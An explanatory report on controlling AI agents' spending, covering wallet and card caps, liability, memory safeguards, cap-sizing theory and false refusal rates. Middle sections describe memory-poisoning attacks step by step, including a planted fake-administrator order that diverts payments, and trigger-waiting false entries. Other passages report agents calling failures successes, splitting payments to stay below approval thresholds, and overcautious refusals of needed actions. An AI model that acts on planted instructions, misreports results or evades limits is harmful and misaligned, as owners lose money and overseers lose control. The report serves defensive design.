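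The suggested rules include a cap of about one digital dollar per payment, an hourly or daily cap, an allowlist, and human approval above a chosen amount. Only the hourly or daily cap and the allowlist would help against the licence reseller, because its $0.50 swaps are probably too small to exceed the per-payment cap or require human approval.

The vault's balance works as another cap, because the agent can't spend more than the vault holds. Fireblocks recommends keeping the balance small and topping it up on a schedule. If the firm tops up the vault to $60 once a week, the reseller can empty it five times in 30 days and take $300. A daily cap of $5 lowers this to $150.

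Fireblocks also recommends a separate vault for each agent or each team's agents, so that an attacker who takes over one can't reach the others' money. But the balances of separate vaults add up. An owner who is more worried about resellers than about hackers might therefore prefer a shared vault, or could divide one agent's budget among the separate vaults.

Every payment leaves a record on the blockchain and another with the facilitator, the service that settles payments for the merchant. An accountant could add these up and find that the reseller had taken $200 in a day, but the records don't stop the next payment.

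Circle enforces its totals when the agent sends a request. Its wallets have caps per transaction, day, week and month, and an owner who sets a custom limit must set all four. An owner who sets none gets a default limit of 100 digital dollars a month. The licence reseller would reach that limit after 200 swaps, or 12 hours, and the agent could then make no more payments under it until the month ended.

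Some payments bypass these checks. On many blockchains, a wallet's owner can give another party an allowance, which is permission to withdraw up to a certain amount of a token. The token's contract records the allowance and reduces it with each withdrawal. Circle counts the full allowance against the caps when the agent grants it, so the caps already account for later withdrawals. However, its policies don't cancel existing allowances, which the other party can use without going through Circle.

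Suppose the firm gave the reseller's contract a $1,000 allowance last year and has now set a $5 daily cap. The reseller can still collect for 2,000 swaps, or five days' worth, without affecting Circle's total. The token contract will stop the withdrawals at $1,000, not at the $5 a day the firm thinks it set. The firm should cancel old allowances before relying on a new cap.

Circle's allowlists have a similar gap. A contract allowlist checks which contract the agent calls, so if the list includes the contract for digital dollars, the agent can grant an allowance to anyone unless the owner also adds a rule about recipients.

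### Cards for agents

A card issuer can keep a running total of what an agent spends, because it sees every charge on the card, whichever software or website the agent used. Stripe's cards, for example, have daily limits.

Visa announced a version for OpenAI's agents in June 2026. The agent uses a token, a substitute for the card number that is tied to that agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that users would be able to set spending caps, restrict merchants and require approvals. Global News added that agents could use the cards only at merchants OpenAI had approved. That is an allowlist, but OpenAI chooses the merchants, so it would stop the licence reseller only if OpenAI had a reason to exclude that reseller.

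When AI agents pay with tokens linked to a card, the owner needs to know whether a spending cap applies to each token or to the card. If it applies to each token, the agents together can spend the sum of their caps, unless the card has a lower cap of its own.

OpenAI's wallet, launched on November 13, 2026, is more restrictive for now. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), agents never see the card details, and every purchase needs a security check. The user has to approve each payment, so the licence reseller would need 400 approvals a day, which most people would notice. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate purchases later within limits on spending, category or time. Those limits would then have to provide the protection that approvals provide now.

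In the opinion piece *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) argues that requiring approval for every purchase can't last, because an agent that needs it is only a faster checkout button. If so, the current arrangement is little evidence of how card limits will perform against repeated small losses once approval is no longer required. The wallet is also available only to American Pro subscribers, a small part of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week.

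An issuing bank has less information than a mandate verifier. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported from a banking conference that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. The bank could notice 400 identical charges from one reseller in a day without knowing whether the firm using the agent wanted them.

### Who bears the loss

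Several large American banks are restricting AI agents or plan to. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reported in October that Citi doesn't let outside agents log into customers' accounts or make transactions from them. Bank of America is limiting these agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments an agent authorizes, and JPMorgan Chase also plans to block outside agents.

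Wells Fargo has instead addressed outside AI tools in its terms, announcing new wording effective November 24 in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). According to *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), customers now have to bear the cost of what their agents do with the account, even when the agents make mistakes. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the agreement as treating an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you". Under such terms, a firm that gives its agent $60 a day should treat the whole $60 as money it could lose.

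Card payments offer somewhat more protection. OpenAI's wallet keeps the existing card protections for eligible disputes, and Visa told Fortune (2026) that it would handle disputes over agents' purchases under essentially the same rules as other disputes. But those rules work best when somebody stole the card or the goods never arrived. Wagman describes an agent that books a family holiday within its $5,000 budget but chooses the wrong weekend and a hotel far from the beach. The user authorized the spending, and the merchants delivered what the agent ordered. Existing dispute procedures may help here, but they don't clearly settle who should bear the loss.

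The licence swaps are the same kind of case, since the agent asked for each licence and the reseller delivered it. AP2's signed mandates and receipts would probably help the reseller in a dispute, because they would prove that all 400 payments were within the limits the firm had approved. The firm would have to argue about the series as a whole, and AP2 leaves dispute handling to others. Fireblocks warns that blockchain transfers are irreversible, so a dispute over payments made that way may never reach that argument.

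Even when every company keeps accurate records, nobody may be able to connect a payment to the task behind it. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has the order, the payment service has the charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction, but none of these records links the charge to the instruction. A US Senate bill introduced in July, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do, but it would not expressly require evidence that connects the different companies' systems.

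Lawyers expect litigation over how consumer protection law applies, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. Wagman would prefer to settle the question in advance, for example by placing the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Card networks did something similar when they made companies that hadn't adopted chip cards pay for some counterfeit fraud.

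In the licence example, it isn't clear who should bear the loss under this test. The firm could easily have set a quota of ten swaps, which suggests that it should. But it would have had to foresee the problem, while the wallet company could have offered the quota as a default to every customer. Wallet companies have less reason to offer such a default if owners always bear the loss, but if the companies bear it, they will probably set low limits for everyone and refuse more honest payments.

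## What an agent's own memory can do, and how it fails

If the wallet company offers no suitable limit, an owner can instead use a memory-based safeguard, which relies on the agent itself to remember past trades or commitments across sessions. The simplest is a log of past trades that the agent reads at the start of each session. A record of commitments, such as "keep licence A until June", lets it stick to an earlier plan. Notes on counterparties can record, for example, what each supplier has charged. With learned refusal, the agent recognises a loss, writes down what caused it and turns down similar offers later.

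Suppose the licence agent keeps a log. It swaps A for B, then B for C, and records both trades. When the reseller offers A for C, the agent reads that it started with A and sees that accepting would leave it with the same licence and $1.50 less. It refuses, having lost $1.00.

A no-reversal rule stops the loss at the same point, but an agent with a log can make exceptions. If licence C doesn't work with the firm's other software, the agent can decide that getting A back is worth the fee. With the log, it can also question a price of $10.00 for the part that cost $9.50 in March.

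The log contains only facts. Under the firm's instruction, the agent still ranks A above C, so it refuses the trade only if it gives more weight to the lost $1.50 than to that ranking.

Agents also use their memories less flexibly than this example assumes. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) found that coding agents tended to follow remembered solutions without reassessing them for the current task. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents that had used a tool successfully stopped checking its results. When the tool changed without notice, they reported failures as successes, and if its documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents with no experience. The licence agent might likewise stop checking its swaps after reading a log full of completed ones.

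### Memory in repeated dealings

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) tested buyers that could see their own past prices, choices and payoffs. In each market, four GPT-5.1 buyers dealt with four GPT-5.1 sellers for 16 rounds. Each buyer had either a small or a large problem, and only the sellers knew which. A seller could do cheap work that fixed only small problems and still charge the higher price. A solved problem was worth $10 to the buyer, and a buyer that stayed out of the market received $1.60 for the round.

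In some markets the sellers had fixed labels, so a buyer could tell which one had cheated it. The table shows the four buyers' total earnings over 16 rounds. They would have earned $102 by never trading.

| Sellers' objective | Buyers can't identify sellers | Buyers can identify sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise their own payoff | $160 | $55 |
| None stated | $103 | $184 |

When sellers were selfish, buyers that could identify them did worse than if they had stayed out of the market. These buyers kept returning despite their losses once prices were low enough. Being able to identify sellers helped buyers when the sellers had no stated objective, but partly because those sellers cheated less when they could be identified, so the benefit doesn't show that the buyers used their records well.

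A simulation of trade talks between countries gave a more encouraging result. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) ran a GPT-4o-mini agent through 20 consecutive episodes and scored the economic results of its agreements. The agent's average score rose from 58.2 in the first three episodes to 73.2 in the last three. With its memory reset after each episode, the score still rose from 58.4 to 65.2, so something other than memory must explain almost half of the first rise. The eight-point gap between the two final scores is a better estimate of what memory added than the full 15-point rise, though it comes from only three series of episodes.

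Accurate notes on a counterparty may not lead to better deals. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave negotiating agents information about the other side's preferences. The agents understood this information early and accurately, but it didn't reliably improve their results. Opening offers had more influence on the final agreement.

### Shortened logs and separate copies

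A log eventually becomes too long for the model's context window. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes two ways to shorten it. The software can keep only the most recent turns, which discards everything earlier, including any constraints. Or it can replace older text with a summary, which is called compaction. If the summary omits something important, nobody gets a warning, and the missing part can't be recovered once the original is gone.

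If the licence agent's log keeps only the latest swap, the agent can't see that it once gave up the licence now on offer, so it goes round the ring as before and loses $200 a day. Two entries are enough to detect a ring of three licences, but they fail if the reseller uses a longer ring or if the agent's ordinary purchases push the old swaps out of the log.

Compaction is most likely to lose the kind of instruction that protects an owner. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real sessions in which users had given agents 269 constraints. About 81% survived compaction. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 36.8% of the rules about what not to do. An agent can often work out the requirements again from what it has already built, but it can't recover a rule such as "make no more than ten swaps a day" that way.

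*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, reports a test in which an average of only 17% of constraints survived. The two figures come from different material, so neither is a general rate. Extracting the constraints and keeping them separate from the summary preserved most of them in the harsher test.

Copies of an agent also need a shared log. Ten licence agents with separate logs can each make two swaps before refusing the third, losing $10 in total. If the firm's software starts a new copy with an empty log for every offer, the agent is effectively stateless again and the firm loses $200 a day. A shared log largely solves this, but it exposes every copy to any false entry.

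### Wrong entries and ignored entries

When a log is too long to read in full, the software has to search it, often for entries similar in meaning to the current request. If the reseller describes the return to licence A as a "support upgrade", the search may miss the earlier swap.

The search can also return an entry that is no longer true. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that once earlier facts had reversed, agents whose memory only added entries did worse than agents with no memory. Revoking the contradicted entries kept the agents accurate. For a purchasing agent, an old note that $10.00 is a fair price could lead it to overpay after the market price falls to $9.50.

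*Know It, Act on It* (2026) describes a two-step test for finding where a memory fails. The researchers applied it to 722 cases in which an agent could state a user's preference when asked but didn't act on it.

1. They gave the agent the relevant passage from the earlier conversation. If it now acted correctly, the search had been at fault.
2. If it still failed, they stated the preference in plain words. If that worked, the agent had failed to extract the preference from the passage. If not, it had failed to apply a preference it plainly had.

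An owner could test the licence agent the same way, by showing it the two earlier swaps and then, if necessary, telling it that the next swap would leave it with A again and $1.50 less.

Better search solves only part of the problem. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) examined 100 failed responses from a system that plays characters in long conversations. In 64 of them, the model had received the memory it needed. The researchers chose the sample to study failures to use memories, so the share may differ elsewhere. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) likewise found that agents often retrieve a relevant memory and then misjudge how it applies to the task.

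To learn to refuse a losing trade, an agent has to understand why it lost. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents retried visual puzzles after getting stuck, and 79% of the retries ended in the same dead end. Agents with the full history returned to it at least as often as those without. In all 24 of the summaries they had written, the agents blamed something like a click that hadn't registered instead of the real cause. The licence agent would have to write that the three licences form a ring. It is more likely to write that it paid $0.50 for a better licence, because that is how each swap looks to it.

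### False entries planted by a counterparty

A dishonest counterparty can also try to write to the agent's memory. In an early demonstration, *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker could plant an instruction in one conversation that diverted a payment in another. They used ElizaOS, open-source software for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media.

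1. The attacker sends the agent a message on the chat platform Discord. It contains a fake administrator's order to send all transfers to the attacker's address, a made-up reply in which the agent agrees, and a harmless question about flowers.
2. The agent answers only the question, but the software stores the whole message.
3. Another user, on the social network X, asks the agent to send cryptocurrency to a different address.
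4. The agent reads the stored conversation, which all platforms share, and sends the money to the attacker.

This transfer used test currency. In a later set of simulated tasks, Patlan and colleagues found that planted memories succeeded 55.1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four models they tested. The same model resisted almost all ordinary prompt injections. The memories probably worked better because they looked like instructions the agent had already accepted. Training a smaller model on examples of these attacks cut their success from 85.1% to 1.7%, but only in single-step tasks.

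Those models are now old. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also objected that another early study with high success rates had mostly used idealised conditions. Later experiments gave attackers less access and still found high success rates. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026), the attacker could only send emails and calendar invitations. Across five memory systems and four models, the agents stored about 98% of the false entries and acted on about 60%.

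In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid false memories in documents and other outside material. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 meant to change an agent's actions. Once an agent had retrieved a false memory, it did what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. Models therefore seem to differ more in how often they store false memories than in how often they act on them after retrieval.

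Software can check each memory entry before storing it, but some entries do harm only later or when combined with others. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds in 1,227 cases with ten models. The table shows how often the attacks changed the agents' behaviour.

| Defence | All attacks | One false entry | Several entries that mislead together | An entry that waits for a trigger |
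|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before storing | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Combined defences | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The licence reseller could plant two notes, one saying that the firm rotates its licences and one saying that the seller refunds rotation fees each month. Neither looks dangerous alone, but together they give the agent a reason to ignore its log. A note such as "when holding C, always accept A" has no effect until the agent holds C. Gao and colleagues also found that false entries did more damage when they came from tools or other agents than when they came from users. This is a concern for a trading agent, which gets much of its information from tools and other agents.

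The combined defences lowered accuracy on ordinary work only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%. Torres and colleagues had similar success with a strict policy on what to store and a second check at retrieval. Together, these two measures cut the attack success rate to below 12% on average for three models and to 20% for the fourth, with little loss of usefulness. But the attackers in that test didn't know about the defence, so they couldn't adapt to it.

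Even a 12% success rate is high if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, twenty attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. A single false entry could then affect many later trades.

Memory software can also make a seller's claim look more reliable than it was. It may condense the note "The reseller says that A now includes support" to "A now includes support." *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that memories lost restrictions tied to their source this way in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing each memory with a label showing its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

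### Records the agent can read but not change

*When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, d'Oleire Uquillas's summary of the ElizaOS work for general readers, advises that payments should never depend on memory alone. An owner can follow this advice and still let the agent use its judgement. The payment software writes the log, the agent reads it, and the enforcement point applies a fixed limit whatever the agent concludes.

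All copies of the agent can share such a log. It should contain amounts, payees, items and times but no text from the seller, because a payment description could carry a false instruction.

Suppose the licence agent's memory works on 27 days of a month and fails completely on the other three. With memory alone, the firm loses $1 before the agent first refuses and $200 on each bad day, for a total of $601. With only a quota of ten swaps a day, it can lose $150 over the month. With both, it loses $16, because the agent still refuses swaps on the good days after the first $1, and the quota limits the loss on each bad day to $5.

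*TradeWar* also divides the work between a language model and fixed rules written in ordinary code. The model plans and negotiates, while the code scores past deals, updates each counterparty's profile and checks an agreement before the agent signs. Kong and colleagues note that these checks reject impossible terms but not bad bargains.

An owner may also want proof that nobody has altered the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that links log entries cryptographically, so that changing, deleting or reordering one can be detected. The system doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that outsiders must still trust a company that runs its own log, unless the company also deposits a cryptographic fingerprint of the log somewhere it doesn't control. Such proof is more useful in a dispute with the reseller than for stopping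 the next swap.

### Limits that tighten after losses

The enforcement point can use the outside log to lower a limit when losses recur. Suppose the firm starts with a quota of ten licence swaps a day and halves it, rounding down, after any day on which the agent returned to an earlier licence with less money. If this happens every day, the agent can make ten, five, two and then one swap on successive days, and none after that. The firm loses $9 in total, compared with $150 in 30 days under a fixed quota of ten. Unlike a strict no-reversal rule, this design still lets the agent occasionally return to an earlier licence at a loss when it has a good reason.

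Restoring the quota automatically would weaken it. If seven days without a losing return brought back the full ten swaps, a reseller could trade for two days, wait for seven and start again, taking up to $31 in 30 days. It is safer if the software can tighten the limit but only the owner can loosen it.

The same method can work against overcharging. The enforcement point could lower a supplier's daily cap whenever its price rises above the lowest the firm has paid for the same part. This rule would sometimes penalise a supplier whose costs had risen, so the owner would need a way to correct the cap.

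### Storage and privacy

A purchase log takes little storage. A firm that makes 400 purchases a day and records each in 100 bytes would fill about 15 megabytes a year. Proofs that the log is intact are also small. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needs only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

An agent that relies on a log of its purchases has to reread it in every session. At 30 tokens per purchase and 400 purchases a day, the log would fill a 128,000-token context window in less than eleven days. A ledger with one line for each licence or part stays much shorter, but it gives the agent less information when it considers an exception.

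A detailed log records what the firm buys, from whom and at what price. An agent that can read it might tell the reseller what a competitor charges, as some buyers in earlier tests told sellers their budgets. The design in *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the log's contents by default and lets the owner disclose individual events, but the agent still needs to read the entries it uses.

Ding and colleagues point out that permanent records also conflict with requests to delete personal data, because nobody is allowed to revise the log. The owner could keep the details in ordinary storage and put only their hashes in the permanent log. Deleting the details would then leave the log intact, but the agent could no longer look up what it had bought or how much it had paid. The owner can still keep a running total for a spending cap, because the total doesn't need to include names.

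## What the limits cost in legitimate trade

Any limit that stops the licence reseller can also stop a purchase the firm wants. *AgentGuardian*, a system that learns access rules for agents, includes a standard measure of this cost. *AgentGuardian* (2026) defines it as

**false refusal rate = legitimate requests refused / all legitimate requests**

and counts separately the legitimate tasks that fail because the model itself made a mistake. If an agent completes 65 of 100 tasks without limits and 60 with them, the limits have cost it about five tasks, not 40.

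A limit can also cost money even when it blocks nothing. Checks take time, and a purchase that waits for approval may come too late. Money reserved for one payment can't be used for another, which is partly why Khan's budgeting software rejected tasks while a fifth of the money was unspent. An allowlist may keep the firm from buying from a cheaper supplier, and nobody will notice if the agent never asks to buy there.

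Approvals also take people's time. Suppose an employee who costs the firm $30 an hour needs two minutes to check a payment. Each check then costs $1, which is reasonable for a $90 purchase but twice the price of a licence swap. Checking all 400 daily swaps would take more than 13 hours and cost $400, twice what the reseller takes in.

### Choosing the size of a cap

Suppose the agent's honest purchases on a given day would come to D dollars. For every dollar of them that the cap refuses, the firm loses v, over and above the dollar it keeps. With probability p, an exploiter appears and takes whatever headroom the honest purchases have left. The expected daily cost of a cap B is then

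**v × E[max(D − B, 0)] + p × E[max(B − D, 0)]**

where E stands for the average over many days. The first term is the cost of refused purchases, and the second is the expected loss to the exploiter. Raising the cap by a dollar saves v on days when honest demand exceeds it, and adds an expected loss of p on the other days. At the best cap these two effects are equal, so

**P(D ≤ B) = v / (v + p)**

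Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many newspapers to stock. With v = 0.20, p = 0.05 and demand equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $100, the right-hand side is 0.8 and the best cap is $80, which refuses some honest spending on one day in five. The expected cost is $2.00 a day, with 40 cents from refused purchases and $1.60 from exploitation. A cap of $60 or $100 would raise it to $2.50.

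These numbers are only an illustration, and a real owner would struggle to estimate p. The table shows how much depends on it.

| Chance of exploitation each day (p) | Best cap | Expected daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $95.24 | $0.48 |
| 5% | $80.00 | $2.00 |
| 20% | $50.00 | $5.00 |
| 100% | $16.67 | $8.33 |

The licence reseller comes every day, so the last row applies to it. The value of p depends on how often exploiters appear and how often the agent falls for them, which varies greatly between models. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), two models each faced nine attempts to charge them twice for the same data. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid every time. Nine refusals are compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 28%, so an owner shouldn't set p to zero for Opus 5.5. An agent without memory would also need to see its earlier receipts to match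 that result.

The benchmark's recommendations are to set each model's spending authority by its measured performance and to check receipts and prices before payment. Repeat charges and prices above the listed one made up 112 of the 141 recorded scams, so these two checks could catch most of them without lowering the cap. Bad payments may be a small part of a good model's waste. Claude Fable 5.2 wasted an estimated $21.00 of every $100, but $19.60 of that came from research answers that missed points, which no payment limit would prevent.

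In the formula, honest purchases come first and the exploiter takes what remains. If the exploiter starts at midnight, it takes the whole cap. With the original numbers, the best cap falls only to $73.68, but the expected cost rises to $4.84 a day. If such an exploiter came more often than one day in six, the best cap would be zero, and the firm would need a control that treats the exploiter differently from other sellers.

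Another assumption is that the agent can buy part of what it needs. Suppose the firm needs $10 of data on nine days out of ten and a single $90 report on the tenth. The formula gives a cap of $10, which blocks the report and costs the firm an average of $1.80 a day. A $90 cap would cost $3.60 a day in expected exploitation. The firm would do better to keep the $10 cap and have an employee approve the report, because the approval costs an average of only $0.10 a day.

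The formula also gives every refused dollar the same value. A stateless agent may spend the day's money on trivial purchases before an important one comes up, so a refusal can cost more than v indicates.

### When a simple cap is the best rule

The newsvendor formula finds the best size for a cap, but another kind of rule might work better than any cap. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied this choice for people who want to save but know they will be tempted to spend. They will later learn how badly they need the money, and nobody else can check. A strict rule prevents overspending, but it also keeps them from acting on what they learn.

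The same mathematics applies to other cases in which someone delegates spending to a better-informed but biased party. One of the paper's examples is a government that values public spending more than its citizens do. If g is public spending, c is what remains for private use and θ is how much the spending is needed, the two sides want to maximise

**Citizens: θU(g) + W(c)**

**Government: (θ/β)U(g) + W(c), with β below 1**

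where U and W measure the benefit from each kind of spending. With β = 0.8, the government acts as if every need were 25% greater than it is. An AI agent that is too ready to buy puts its owner in much the same position as these citizens.

Amador and colleagues prove that the best rule always allows the same spending for all of the greatest needs. Suppose needs range from 0 to 2, and a government with a need above 1.6 wants to spend more than its citizens would want even if the need were 2. No possible need could justify that much spending, so the citizens gain nothing by letting the government spend more at 1.9 than at 1.7. If all needs are equally likely, the formulas in the paper imply a cap that affects needs above 1.33, or the top third. The cap equals the amount citizens would choose for the average of those needs, 1.67.

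A simple cap is the best rule overall only if the distribution of needs meets a further condition. Let F(θ) be the share of needs no greater than θ, and f(θ) the density, which shows how common needs of about that size are. Then

**F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)**

must keep rising up to the point where the cap takes effect. For a smooth density, this means that needs may not become rare too quickly as they grow. With β = 0.8, a need that is 1% greater may be at most about 6% rarer. The condition holds when all needs are equally likely, and it holds for almost any distribution if the bias is mild.

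When most needs are small, a few are large and hardly any lie between, the owner can do better than a simple cap by also forbidding a range in the middle. For example, an agent might be allowed to spend up to $10 or from $80 to $90, but nothing in between. An agent that wanted to spend $20 would then have to spend either $10 or $80. If most such agents choose $10, the owner saves more on them than it loses on the few that choose $80.

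*Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrects two results from the original paper and shows that the best rule may deliberately waste money, even when the need is greatest. An owner might, for example, attach a fee or a long form to large requests so that the agent makes them only when it has a strong reason.

The theory is less useful for the licence swaps, because it assumes that a biased agent still knows something the owner doesn't. The licence agent wants to swap whether or not the firm needs the new licence, so its request carries no information. In the paper's model with only two levels of need, it is best to fix the amount and leave the agent no choice once the bias is large enough relative to the gap between the levels. For licence swaps, that amount could be zero unless a person confirms the change.

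An owner who can check requests has another option, a cap with an escape clause. The agent acts freely below the cap, and above it can ask for a check and then take the action that the facts justify. In *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared show that this rule is best if checking is cheap enough. If checks are more expensive, the owner may do better to require them only for requests of intermediate size.

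*Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for delegating decisions, gives an example of such a clause. An agent with limits of $5,000 and $25,000 pays a routine $3,800 invoice from an established vendor. When it proposes a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, the request goes to an employee with the authority to approve that amount. Her approval applies only to this payment, and the agent's limits stay the same. Without that rule, a reseller could use one justified exception to raise the limit for every later payment.

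### Approval thresholds in public purchasing

Governments have long used rules of this kind for their own buyers. US federal officers can use a simple procedure for contracts below a certain amount but must follow many more rules above it. In *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, Carril (2022) studied what happened when the government raised this threshold from $100,000 to $150,000 in 2011.

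Many contracts were worth just less than the threshold and few were worth just more. Officers had made some purchases smaller to stay below it and avoid the rules, and had given up others. Carril estimates that raising the threshold led to more than 4,000 additional contracts a year, worth $546 million. These made up 7.5% of contracts between $50,000 and $300,000 and 9.1% of the spending on them. A false refusal rate would not count the purchases that officers had given up, because nobody had refused them.

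The extra rules also didn't improve the contracts. Those above the threshold did worse after signing on measures such as delays and cost overruns, though these measures don't cover whether the government bought the right thing. Carril then built a model with two kinds of officer, some who pursue their agency's aims and others who overpay because they are corrupt or inefficient. Carril used it to estimate that following the extra rules costs an average of $12,800 per contract, that the first kind of officer handles more than 82% of purchases, and that the best threshold for the government would be $345,000. A larger share of officers who overpay would justify a stricter limit, just as a larger p does in the cap formula.

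*The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, covering 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. Some officers received more authority, which reduced their monitors' authority, and some received performance pay. More authority alone lowered prices by 9% without lowering quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. An owner who plans to approve an agent's larger purchases should therefore consider how quickly someone will respond to each request.

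Results from other countries are less favourable. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, report that after a Czech reform let public bodies preselect contractors below new thresholds, many contracts were valued just under them. These contracts were three times as likely to go to firms that could hide their owners. Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, found similar manipulation in Hungary, and Carril notes that more discretion led to worse outcomes there. In Carril's model, discretion does more harm where more officials have aims of their own, which could explain these results.

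An official can stay below a threshold by buying less or by splitting one purchase into several. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) distinguishes the two in Colombian contracts from 2018 to March 2024. Colombian law requires an auction for every purchase in the data but allows simpler auctions below two thresholds. Officials mostly reduced the contract's value near the lower threshold, but seem to have mostly split contracts near the higher one. Manipulation at the lower threshold reduced the final price and had almost no harmful effects.

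An AI agent that can read its own limits might do the same. If payments above $25 need approval, the agent could split a $60 purchase into three payments of $20, though a cumulative cap would still count the full $60. If it buys a smaller package for $24 instead, no rule has failed, but the firm may have lost something useful. The comparison with officials is only suggestive, because officials know the rules well and remember what worked last year.

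### AI agents under restrictions

Tests on AI agents show how quickly false refusals grow as a limit gets stricter. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a gateway that checks agents' requests against a policy and a risk threshold, and refuses more of them when the threshold is lower. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of requests.

| Risk threshold | Attacks blocked, of 1,093 | Legitimate requests refused, of 555 |
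|---|---|---|
| 90 | 805 | 20 |
| 75 | 815 | 26 |
| 60 | 907 | 103 |
| 50 | 1,002 | 209 |
| 40 | 1,071 | 345 |
| 25 | 1,092 | 499 |

The researchers chose a threshold of 75. Lowering it to 60 would block 92 more attacks and refuse 77 more legitimate requests. The last step, from 40 to 25, would block only 21 more attacks and refuse another 154 legitimate requests, about seven for each additional attack blocked.

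More specific rules can do better than a general risk score. When the same gateway checked where an action was directed and whether it matched the user's request, it allowed every step needed for 91 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, including 15 of 16 banking tasks. It also blocked 89% of the attackers' goals that it could have stopped. Five of the six legitimate tasks that failed involved inviting someone whose email address the agent had found on a web page. In the sixth, the gateway didn't recognise the wording of a request to change a scheduled payment. These results come from replaying the correct steps, so they don't show how a live agent would react to a refusal.

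*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports even fewer false refusals for a control that tracks the progress of airline service tasks. The control refused none of 49 correct changes to bookings. On an older version of the tasks, it refused one of 55, but in that case the supposedly correct solution broke the airline's policy.

*APort Vault* (2026) tested an allowlist of payment recipients that the model could not change. Payments went to someone not on the list in 140 of 76,842 test runs without the allowlist and in none of the 69,297 runs with it. Of the runs with the allowlist, 25,370 still contained a successful payment. The test used the same list to decide which payments were legitimate, so it can't show how often an owner would want to pay someone who isn't on it. By contrast, in the normal scenario tested by Uddin and colleagues, the $100 daily budget blocked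 half the honest requests.

A policy that depends on an agent's earlier steps can allow more than a plain list of permitted tools. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, compared agents with no policy, agents with a tool list, and agents with a policy that also tracks their earlier steps. A history-based policy of this kind can, for example, allow a refund only to someone in the transaction history and only for the amount recorded there. On 20 long tasks run with each of four models, agents with the history-based policy completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 for agents with no policy. Agents with a tool list did worse with three of the four models.

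The tool lists did worse partly because a list can only allow a tool for every use or ban it entirely. In one task, the user asked the agent to carry out an emailed to-do list. The model that wrote the tool list banned sending email because it seemed risky, so the agent failed when the to-do list called for a reply. The more detailed policy allowed email only to the sender.

Tiffany and colleagues also report that after a refusal on a long task, agents found an acceptable alternative within one retry in 84% of cases. On the short AgentDojo tasks, only 17 of 54 refused actions were followed by an allowed one, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Most of those refusals blocked the action the task required, such as changing a payment, so the agent had no other way to finish. Wrongly refusing a payment probably does more damage than wrongly refusing a search.

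The detailed policy also increased the average time for a long task from 548 seconds to 679, mainly because a model took 148 seconds to write the policy. Checking a fixed rule took less than a thousandth of a second, so a spending cap or quota that the owner has already set would add very little delay unless a person has to approve the payment.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested a broader set of restrictions on 12 coding agents. The agents lost administrator rights and could not change most system files, and an allowlist limited them to 205 internet domains. Their success rates on 89 tasks fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate and the largest rise in cost.

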